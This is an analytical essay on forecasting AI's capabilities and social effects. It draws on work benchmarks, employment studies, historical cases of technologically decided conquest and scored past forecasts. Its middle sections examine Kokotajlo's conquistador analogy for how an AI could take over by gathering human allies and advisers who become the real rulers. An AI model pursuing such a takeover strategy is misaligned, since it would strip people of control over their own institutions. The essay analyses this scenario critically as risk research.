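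A new round followed in November, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have similar scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and struggle to identify the most important findings.

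These tests make AI look somewhat less useful than it is. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops each task once AI has mastered it, only tasks that AI can't yet do will remain. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements can also save someone time, even if nobody would publish it unedited.

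Steady improvement could still produce a sudden economic effect. Suppose a piece of work must meet ten requirements to be acceptable, and success on each is independent of the others. A system that meets each requirement 65% of the time produces acceptable work about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰). If it meets each requirement 82% of the time, about 14% of its work is acceptable, and if it meets each 98% of the time, about 82% is. An employer might find the system useless for years and then hand most of the job to it within months. Hong and colleagues expect something like this as AI reaches the human standard in more tasks.

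Benchmarks alone are a poor way to predict when AI will have large economic effects. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends had implied. OpenAI's figures also improved more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario had projected. Both companies have expert users and strong reasons to adopt AI quickly, so overcautious managers can't explain their difficulties.

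### Jobs

Early studies of employment have produced different results, partly because they cover different workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. Young workers' employment fell mainly where AI tends to automate tasks instead of helping people do them.

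Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including programmers, teachers and accountants. Most employers encouraged chatbot use, and users reported saving about 3% of their time. Yet earnings and hours had barely changed, and the researchers could rule out average effects of more than about 2%. Yale University's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet was new.

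Small average effects can hide a large effect on new entrants, because firms often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. But AI may not explain all of the fall among young workers, since technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. All three studies also cover 2025 or earlier, before near-daily use of AI more than doubled in the United States. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports a Census Bureau survey from June 2025 in which about 57% of adults said someone in their household had recently used AI, but only 4.5% had used it instead of hiring a person.

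## Cases in which technology was decisive

New technology has sometimes settled contests quickly and for a long time. Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914, according to a count that the historian Daniel Headrick (2010) cites in *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to his book *Power over Peoples*. A forecast based on the assumption that new weapons always fall short of expectations would have badly underestimated this expansion.

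### The conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used three historical conquests to argue that an AI could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him. Afonso de Albuquerque took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

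Kokotajlo argues that Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso had better technology than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly better. Aztec warriors could kill a man in armour, and some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest of the conquerors' success to strategic and diplomatic cunning gained from experience. Pizarro, for example, could copy Cortés's methods, while the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' defeat. If small advantages in technology and cunning were enough for these men, an AI might not need miraculous weapons.

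Kokotajlo attributes to cunning whatever technology doesn't explain, so he may be crediting cunning with the effects of other causes he left out. Matthew Barnett and other readers thought he had left out the main cause, disease. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did, killing the emperor and his heir and setting off a civil war.

Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso, and that the American empires would have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards even after losing 90% of their people. An empire with 1,000 soldiers for every Spaniard would still have had 100 for each. This argument assumes that a state's power falls in proportion to its population, but a state that has lost its ruler, its generals and its harvest may be unable to use its remaining soldiers. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the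 concession after reading three long histories.

The order of events in Mexico is a rough test of Kokotajlo's view. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage before smallpox struck the city, which supports it. But in the summer of 1520, also before the epidemic, the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés took the city only on his second attempt, after smallpox had spread and he had gained many more allies. Kirkus Reviews adds that most of the story of Moctezuma's submission comes from a letter Cortés wrote to his king, so his early control may have been weaker than he claimed.

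### Whose victory it was

By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies at the final assault, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army, which was about as large as the Aztec army. Publishers Weekly's review of historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war.

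Restall attributes the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire to several factors, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. Disease and political division come first. People were loyal to their own city-states, so many saw no reason to defend the empire. Weapons mattered less, and the most useful was the steel sword, because cannons were hard to move and damp spoiled gunpowder. The Aztecs also fought to take captives while the Spaniards fought to kill, and the Spaniards had no homes or families nearby to protect. Almost any invader, cunning or not, would have that last advantage.

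The most important ally was the city-state of Tlaxcala. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades, and that its people fought the Spaniards before joining them. Tlaxcala then provided tens of thousands of warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a refuge. Carballo thinks the conquest would have been impossible without such allies.

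Kokotajlo can accept all this. In a talk later in 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. Alliances explain how the Spaniards won, but not why they, rather than the Tlaxcalans, ended up ruling Mexico. Carballo suggests that the allies misunderstood what they were joining. In central Mexico, a dominant city taxed its subjects and mostly left their politics and religion alone, while Spain was building an empire it would control directly. Tlaxcala did, however, keep some autonomy for the rest of the century.

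The objection about disease doesn't apply to Afonso's campaign, but he took ports rather than empires. Headrick notes that the Portuguese met little resistance on the open ocean and suffered serious reverses in narrow seas. Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but that year Afonso failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea. According to a review in Connections of Headrick's book, fifteenth-century Western technology was little different from that of rival civilisations and in some respects inferior. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that a small lead can sometimes be enough, at least for seizing ports.

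He also thinks that the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes. But according to the publisher's description of Headrick's *Power over Peoples*, the weapons and methods used to conquer Mexico and Peru failed in Chile and Africa. In Chile, the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback and killed two Spanish governors in the sixteenth century. The three conquests show that a small force can take over a much larger society, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed.

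### Steamers, quinine and rifles

By the early nineteenth century, European conquest was slowing. Headrick cites the British defeat in Afghanistan, the very costly French conquest of Algeria and many failed attempts to enter sub-Saharan Africa. He credits Britain's earlier conquest of India more to tactics and organisation than to weapons.

He attributes the rapid expansion that followed largely to three technologies. Steam-powered gunboats could travel up rivers that sailing ships could not enter. Quinine protected Europeans against malaria. Breech-loading rifles, which load from the rear of the barrel, fired several times faster than older muskets, and soldiers could reload them lying down. Machine guns later widened the gap in firepower.

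These technologies did more together than alone. In 1841 a British expedition took steamers up the River Niger and lost about a third of its Europeans, mostly to fever. In 1854 the members of another expedition took quinine daily, and all the Europeans survived. Steamers had been available for more than a decade before quinine made them useful in the African interior.

The battle of Omdurman, in Sudan, shows how wide the gap in weapons had become. On 2 September 1898 General Herbert Kitchener's army of 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese troops faced 35,000 to 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state. The Mahdists, many of whom had only spears or old rifles, charged across open ground in daylight. Kitchener's artillery opened fire at about 2,750 metres, and nobody in the first attack got within 50 metres of his line. About 12,000 Mahdists died, compared with 48 of Kitchener's men.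 Twenty-one of the 48 died in a cavalry charge in which the British relied mainly on lances and swords.

Even so, Kitchener needed a capable army to use his weapons. In 1883 the Mahdists had destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 that had breech-loading rifles and artillery but was poorly trained and short of water. Kitchener spent more than two years advancing up the Nile and building a railway across the desert before he fought at Omdurman. The Mahdists also chose a very poor way to attack, and he would probably have lost far more men if they had fought at night or ambushed him.

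### Ethiopia buys the same weapons

An Ethiopian army had defeated an Italian one at Adwa on 1 March 1896, two and a half years before Omdurman. Emperor Menelik II had at least 73,000 men, most of them with modern rifles, against 14,500 to 17,800 Italian and colonial troops. Waktola reports that nearly 43% of the Italian force were killed, wounded or missing. Including the roughly 3,900 prisoners would raise the figure to more than 60%.

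Menelik had spent years acquiring those rifles. Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources*, a history textbook, reports that he bought arms from Russia, France, Germany, Britain and Italy. Forgotten Weapons, a website about historical firearms, says that Russia wanted to help a fellow Orthodox country and France wanted to obstruct Italy. Italy had promised him military supplies in a treaty of 1889. According to allAfrica, Menelik used commercial rivalries between European countries to get around embargoes meant to keep inland rulers weak. African Arguments' *The Untold Story of the Battle of Adowa* adds that his Swiss adviser, Alfred Ilg, set up an ammunition factory in Addis Ababa so that Ethiopia would not depend on foreign powers for bullets.

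Ethiopia did not need a European-style army to use these weapons. The historian Richard Caulk writes in *Firearms and princely power in Ethiopia in the nineteenth century* that rifles became essential to anyone competing for national leadership, but that no such army followed. Menelik called up the forces of provincial rulers. Italian officials had tried to turn the leaders of Tigray, a northern province, against him, but he had won those leaders over by 1894.

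The rifles were only one reason for the victory. Menelik's army was about five times as large as the Italian one, and the Italian columns lost contact with each other in mountains they had mapped badly. Some Italians also had obsolete rifles because their general wanted to use up old cartridges. But Ethiopia could not have exploited these mistakes so fully with spears. When Italy returned in 1935 with tanks, aircraft and poison gas, which Ethiopia could not match, it won within about seven months.

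### The better rifle wins, then loses

Both sides in the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 were industrialising European powers with large armies, but their infantry weapons differed. The Prussians had the needle gun, a breech-loader that could fire up to five shots a minute, while the Austrian muzzle-loader fired one or two. The Austrians won at Trautenau on 27 June but lost about 4,800 men to Prussia's 1,300. Six days later, at Königgrätz, each side had more than 200,000 men. Prussia lost about 9,000, while Austria and its Saxon allies lost about 44,000, half of them prisoners. The war ended within weeks, and Austria permanently lost its influence over the German states.

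Austria already knew about the needle gun, since Prussia had adopted it in 1841 and Austrian troops had fought beside Prussians carrying it in 1864. But Austria's generals still relied on massed bayonet charges, which made their troops easy targets for the faster-firing gun. Austria's rifle was more accurate at long range and its artillery was better, so different tactics would have reduced Prussia's advantage. Prussia also had an excellent general staff, which used railways to bring three armies together on the battlefield.

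In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the French had the better rifle. The Chassepot, a breech-loader that France adopted in 1866, had about twice the range of the Prussian needle gun. At Saint-Privat in August 1870, the Prussian Guard lost some 8,000 men attacking troops who carried it. But the German states had mobilised faster and brought far more men to the frontier. About six weeks after the war began, they surrounded and captured a French army at Sedan, along with Emperor Napoleon III. France fought on until January 1871 and lost.

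Organisation seems to have mattered more than the rifle in the two wars, because Prussia was better organised in both and won both. However, its new steel artillery was also better than France's in 1870, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of organisation. Königgrätz also shows that a brief lead can have lasting consequences. Austria adopted breech-loaders within about a year but could not undo the peace settlement.

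### When technology decides a contest

The same conditions recur in these cases, although no victory needed all of them.

| Condition | Mexico, 1519–21 | Omdurman, 1898 | Königgrätz, 1866 | Adwa, 1896 (for Italy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide technological gap | In steel, horses and ships | Yes | In rifles only | No |
| Weaker side has no access to the technology | Largely | Largely | No, Austria chose not to adopt it | No |
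| Short contest | About two years | One day, after a campaign of more than two years | Seven weeks | One day, but Italy lost |
| Organisation ready to use the technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Poor |
| Opponents politically divided | Deeply | Partly, since many Sudanese fought for Kitchener | No, but Austria also had to fight Italy | No, Menelik had united them |

The atomic bomb met the first two conditions from 1945 to 1949, but the United States had few bombs and did not try to use its monopoly in a war against the Soviet Union. In the Gulf War, the coalition's training and Iraq's mistakes increased the effect of the gap in equipment. Headrick also warns that a decisive advantage may not last. Around 1900, people outside the West began to acquire modern weapons and learn the tactics for using them. After 1945, France, the Soviet Union and the United States controlled the air in wars against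 insurgents but still lost on the ground.

Between leading AI powers, the hardest condition to meet is that rivals cannot get the technology. A rival could develop a similar system, steal one or obtain one from a third country with its own reasons for helping, much as Russia and France helped Menelik. Advanced chips are harder to copy than software, so a country might still keep its rivals behind for some time. The gap would also have to be wide, or the leader much better organised. The leader would already have capable armed forces and industries, but so would its rivals, and nuclear weapons could make even a short war disastrous for the winner. A brief lead could still matter if the leader used it to gain something that rivals could not reverse after catching up, as Prussia did in 1866.

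The gap between AI and humans could eventually be much wider than the gap between any two human armies. People could not adopt a superintelligence's abilities the way Ethiopians adopted rifles. They could use other AI systems against it if those systems were capable enough and stayed on the humans' side. An AI would begin without soldiers or factories of its own, so it might need human allies. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers gradually becoming the real rulers.

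Political division is the condition most likely to hold in such a contest, because companies and governments already compete with each other. Kirkus Reviews describes Moctezuma as a shrewd strategist who thought he could use the Spaniards to strengthen his own rule, and a government could make the same mistake with a powerful AI. But the Aztecs could not examine the Spaniards before they landed, whereas people build AI systems and can test them, limit what they can access and turn off the computers they run on, as long as people recognise the danger while they still control those computers.

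## How past technology forecasts erred, and why

People remember Baldwin's bomber and the Jeune École's torpedo boat partly because the forecasts failed. Cases chosen for their outcome can't show whether people generally overestimate technology. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasts rely on such anecdotes. People list predictions that look prescient in hindsight or embarrassing failures, depending on whether they think forecasting works.

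### Scoring whole collections

Several researchers have scored large sets of old forecasts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what later happened. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated 100 innovations from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who thought all of them very likely by the end of the century. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored about 300 predictions. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), by a member of the same team, studied forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and covered subjects other than technology as well. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott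 and Perconti, 2018) examined 81 predictions about military equipment in 2020, taken from five sources, including a novel.

| Study | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | The prediction had come true or was coming true | Less than half |
| Albright | The experts' average rating was at least "good", and the innovation had appeared by 2000 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | The event happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
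| Mullins | The same test | 37% of the technology forecasts |
| Kott and Perconti | A working version existed somewhere by 2020, with part marks for near misses | 76% on average |

The results differ so much largely because the studies judged accuracy differently. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a device predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to appear between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to the deadline. They also counted a technology as available if one country had tested a finished system, even if no army had bought it.

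Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant something weaker, but notes that they also listed "less likely" innovations, apparently giving some as much as an 83% chance. They must have thought the innovations on the main list were even more likely, yet fewer than half arrived. The experts gave their lowest ratings to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence.

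Checking a list of predicted inventions can show where forecasters expected too much, but it misses the inventions that nobody foresaw. A failure rate of 55% therefore shows that forecasters were often wrong, not that they overestimated technology as a whole. Kott and Perconti regard the missing inventions as the most serious limitation of their own study.

Dates are a fairer test, because an event can come earlier or later than forecast. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, and so did Mullins. But a forecast date can be compared with the actual date only if the event has happened. Human hibernation for months at a time is decades overdue, but it can't count as late until someone achieves it. Comparing dates therefore probably understates how often forecasters expected too much.

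### What forecasters got right

Forecasts about information technology did best. In Albright's study, about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while every other field scored below about 50%. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with accuracy of 87% for sensing, computing and communication, and 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright attributes the gap to the fact that computing power was already growing steadily in 1967 while its cost fell, which gave forecasters a reliable trend to extend. Mullins found that 48% of forecasts made by extending a measured trend succeeded, compared with only 16% of those made by asking experts.

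Forecasts about new materials have a good record too, like those about information technology. According to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, the share of Wise's collected predictions that proved correct ranged from 18% for housing technology to 78% for new materials. Each of those two fields had only about 20 forecasts, so a few lucky guesses could change how the fields rank.

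The economist John Kay's essay *the future is not what it used to be* (1998) suggests that forecasts in other fields failed because they extended existing trends. Someone who did this in 1966 would have expected far more progress in transport, materials and medicines than occurred, and too little only in electronics. Kay adds that some predictions failed for lack of demand. Automated grocery stores, for example, were technically feasible, but people didn't want them.

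This evidence doesn't show how well people predict a technology's effects on the world. Kott and Perconti deliberately excluded such effects because a weapon's effect depends on whether a war breaks out. One of their 81 forecasts was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. That can be true whether or not drones win wars. In Ukraine, drones have transformed the fighting but have not decided the war.

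The studies that did cover the effects of technology found lower accuracy. Wise found that Americans predicted these effects significantly less accurately than they predicted technical change itself. Mullins counted only 17 of 91 economic forecasts as correct, the worst result for any subject. These results show that effects are harder to predict, but not that people generally overestimate their size or speed.

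### The founders of AI

Muehlhauser (2016) studied what researchers said about AI in its early decades and puts the peak of overoptimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978, and in 1970 he moved his date for an "ultraintelligent" machine to 1994, give or take a decade.

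Some of the most famous failed AI forecasts are less damning than they look. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involved rough surroundings, unusual problems or dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also contained errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and describing a robot as fit to explore the moon alone when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

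Ordinary researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The median answer, between 1992 and 2022, was too early but not absurdly so, and the largest group may turn out to have been right.

Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 expected human-level AI in the medium term, partly because of the earlier failures. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one kind of problem. Some were profitable. One that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. It is therefore misleading to treat the history of AI as one long series of promises about thinking machines.

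### Forecasters who expected too little

More recent forecasters have made the opposite mistake. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt held a contest to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that professional forecasters underestimated the progress, underestimated it again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and still did better than AI experts.

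The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, a mix of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions with known answers. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what AI actually achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
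|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Language models improved at all of these tasks at once, so the tournament's four errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Multiplying the superforecasters' figures gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, but that assumes the results were independent. The tournament also overlaps with Steinhardt's contests, which used two of the same tests. The two sources conflict on whether expertise helped, since AI experts did worse than forecasters in Steinhardt's contests but better than superforecasters on AI in the tournament.

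The same people expected too much of climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters expected and a sixtieth of what the experts expected. A company can raise a test score by building a better model, but making hydrogen cheap takes factories, electricity and customers as well as better technology. These misses fit the idea that people underestimate capability and overestimate how quickly it spreads, though two technologies are a small sample.

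Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Combining their answers helped, but not enough to beat the formula.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel that includes superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a June 2026 round on AI's abilities and overall effect on society, including an update to a forecast first made in 2025. Most of those questions will take years to resolve. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. Dominus (2026) responds in *The Copier Line* that, on questions taken from prediction markets, no forecaster, human or machine, had reliably beaten the market price it was given at the start.

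### Scoring AI scenarios

A scenario describes one possible future in detail, so some of it will be wrong even if its author judged the general direction well. Readers can still check its predictions about what AI would do separately from its predictions about what would happen as a result.

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, the year after his essay on the conquistadors. He expected companies to turn large language models into popular chatbots in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a system built by Meta was beating most human players online by late 2022. His political forecasts were less accurate. He thought AI propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into rival territories, each with its own version of events. The internet has split to some extent, but governments and the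 owners of social networks have caused more of the split than persuasive AI has.

Kokotajlo also helped to write *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, which slightly overestimated AI's capabilities. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best models scored about 75% that August and 81% in November. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal figures showed that AI also progressed more slowly at real research tasks in 2026 than the scenario had projected.

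*AI 2027* predicted turmoil in the market for junior programmers in late 2026, along with new jobs for people who could manage AI. Employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen, which fits the first prediction, though AI may not be the only cause. The scenario's most dramatic events, including AI that outperforms the best human programmers, come in 2027 and later. *AI 2027* presented 2027 as the most likely single year for such AI, not as the year by which it would more likely than not arrive.

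AI researchers as a group expect much slower social change. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. Researchers who allow 69 years between the capability and its full use are not assuming that AI will transform society immediately, and they may have overestimated the delay.

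The record supports only part of the claim that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate how fast it will change society. Tournament forecasters underestimated the scores, but *AI 2027* overestimated them. Very few forecasts of AI's social effects have been scored. The evidence that people expect such effects too soon comes mostly from other technologies, and from enthusiasts who were trying to persuade others.

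### Why people expect too much

The historian David Edgerton blames mistaken forecasts on the way people learn about technology. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argues that histories concentrate on when things were invented and neglect what people used. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than 600,000 horses, which pulled most of its army's guns and supplies, yet it is remembered for its tanks and rockets. Someone who learns history as a series of inventions tends to assume that each new device soon replaced the old ones.

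Edgerton shows that many histories have this bias, but not that it causes bad forecasts. Counting what people use can also mislead, because it makes a new technology look unimportant just before it spreads. In 1941 the German army had far more horses than tanks, but its tanks broke through the Soviet lines.

Selective memory adds to the problem. Suppose promoters call 100 inventions revolutionary and ten prove to be. If history books mention only those ten, readers will think such claims are nearly always right. Few people now remember that serious futurists once expected miners to use nuclear explosives. People can also exaggerate past failures, as they have with Simon and Minsky.

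Demonstrations mislead because people judge machines as they would judge a person. Someone who plays excellent chess can usually also hold a conversation and find the way home. Many early AI researchers, according to Muehlhauser's sources, believed that a program that mastered chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour, but chess programs did not do so. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology seemed to be growing explosively when he visited in 1974, but a few years later its methods were failing on larger problems. The people who stage a demonstration also choose the task. A weak demonstration can be just as misleading, as the dim first laser was.

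In the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises attract money, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip describe how a promise can turn into a requirement. Researchers say a technology will soon be possible, and a government or company pays them to develop it. Rivals then feel obliged to start their own programmes, and soon everyone treats the original promise as a schedule. In 1981, for example, Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and American companies responded by forming a research consortium. Japan's project fell far short of its aims.

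Promises about a technology can help bring about what they predict. For decades, chip manufacturers treated Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, as a target and coordinated their investment to meet it. The research on technological promises consists mainly of case studies, so it explains how exaggeration spreads but not how common it is.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the engineers who produced the evidence knew its weaknesses, while the most confident people were those committed to the programme but not doing the technical work. A government that relies on such officials could receive an overconfident forecast even if nobody meant to deceive it.

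### Motives and truth

Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts most of the blame on vested interests. Investors and AI companies profit if people believe that AGI is near, and Lindsay cites a forecast that spending on American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029. Regulation that the leading companies support could also keep out smaller competitors. Arms manufacturers and military buyers gain if people fear that China or Russia will reach superintelligence first. Lindsay worries that leaders who believe such stories will start wars expecting AI to win them, and that those wars will be long and bloody.

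These motives are real and long-standing. Britain's Air Staff, which produced the inflated estimates of bombing casualties, belonged to the service that wanted more bombers. But Lindsay gives more evidence of people's reasons to exaggerate than of errors in particular forecasts. He accuses Henry Kissinger and his co-authors of contradicting themselves by predicting that AI will bring both order and chaos. In one of the passages he quotes, however, they say that humanity will either lose control of AI or fall under the rule of whoever wins the race, and someone can consistently take both alternatives seriously.

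Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. This is a forecast about capability, so it would not follow even if everyone who promoted AI were dishonest. He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in every cognitive area. His main reason for doubt, taken from the philosopher John Haugeland, is that computers don't care about anything. That might make an AI a bad judge of when to go to war, but it is much less clear why a system would have to care about mathematics or programming to outperform people at them.

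The evidence from 2026 counts heavily against near-certainty that AI will fail to meet Lindsay's strict definition in the next 15 years. AI systems did not yet meet it, but they could already do day-long software tasks and were improving quickly at freelance work. Superforecasters also seemed to have good reasons for giving AI only a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, which it then achieved.

A motive to exaggerate makes a claim weaker evidence without making it false. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a laboratory has made a breakthrough, and it would announce one either way. Outsiders then learn nothing from the announcement, and the chance remains 30%. If the laboratory would always announce a real breakthrough but would claim one only half the time when it had none, an announcement raises the chance to 46% (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5)). An announcement would lower the chance only if the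 laboratory were more likely to claim a breakthrough when it had none than when it had one.

A claim that goes against the speaker's interests deserves more weight. The Harmon committee, led by an air force general, concluded that atomic bombing alone would not stop the Soviet army, which the air force did not want to hear. But people with something to gain are sometimes right too. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, that urged President Roosevelt to help find money for uranium research like Szilard's own. The letter correctly warned that a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb might be possible, but underestimated the weapon by suggesting it might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

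## Arguments that AI capabilities will rise suddenly

Going by AI Impacts' records, a typical measure of technology has about a 0.1% chance of making a large jump in any given year. People who expect AI capabilities to rise suddenly think this average is a poor guide because AI differs from technologies such as ships and telegraph cables. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson that one project's AI might become far more capable than anything else in the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements in many organisations.

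### A missing insight

If intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might discover its principle in one step, and the first system to use it would be far better than any before it. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, which is some reason to think it is simple. AI Impacts answers that few of the many simple things people have invented caused a jump. The group would find the argument compelling if someone showed both that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

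Supporters reply that averages over past inventions lose their value once someone knows how a particular invention works. In 1939 a physicist could learn more about the next bomb from the energy in a uranium nucleus than from the thousand-year history of gunpowder. That is right, but the argument applies to AI only if AI has something that corresponds to fission. Present systems are neural networks, which learn by adjusting billions of numerical settings to fit examples. The first system to use a different mechanism could leap ahead if general intelligence depends on it, but there may be no such leap if bigger and better-trained networks are enough.

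Christiano added an economic objection in 2021. The Wright brothers could surprise the world partly because the first aeroplanes were worth little, so few people were trying to build one. An idea that greatly improves AI is worth billions of dollars, and thousands of well-funded researchers are looking for it, so they will probably find weaker versions first. Yudkowsky replied that adding researchers helps only up to a point, and that no amount of investment guarantees that people will discover a fact of nature gradually.

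Events since 2008 have supported parts of both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself within days to play Go better than any human, without studying human games. This looked like the result of one powerful idea. Language models are about as general as Yudkowsky expected, but companies improved them over several generations by adding computers, data and many refinements, which is closer to what Hanson described.

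In 2022, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better. Progress was much faster than Christiano expected, but the gold medal itself was a small step, since a Google DeepMind system had come within one point of gold a year earlier.

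### Humans and apes

Yudkowsky took the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that a modest improvement in a mind can enormously increase what it can do. Humans have been to the moon, while chimpanzees cannot make a fire. Yet the two lineages separated six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution, and a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's.

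In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for being slightly worse versions of human scientists, whereas AI companies want useful work and so will build and sell the intermediate systems that evolution did not produce. AI Impacts agrees, and adds that humans may owe their success less to cleverer individuals than to groups that share inventions through language. The timing supports this explanation, since *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and people with roughly modern brains lived for most of that time without transforming the world. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago.

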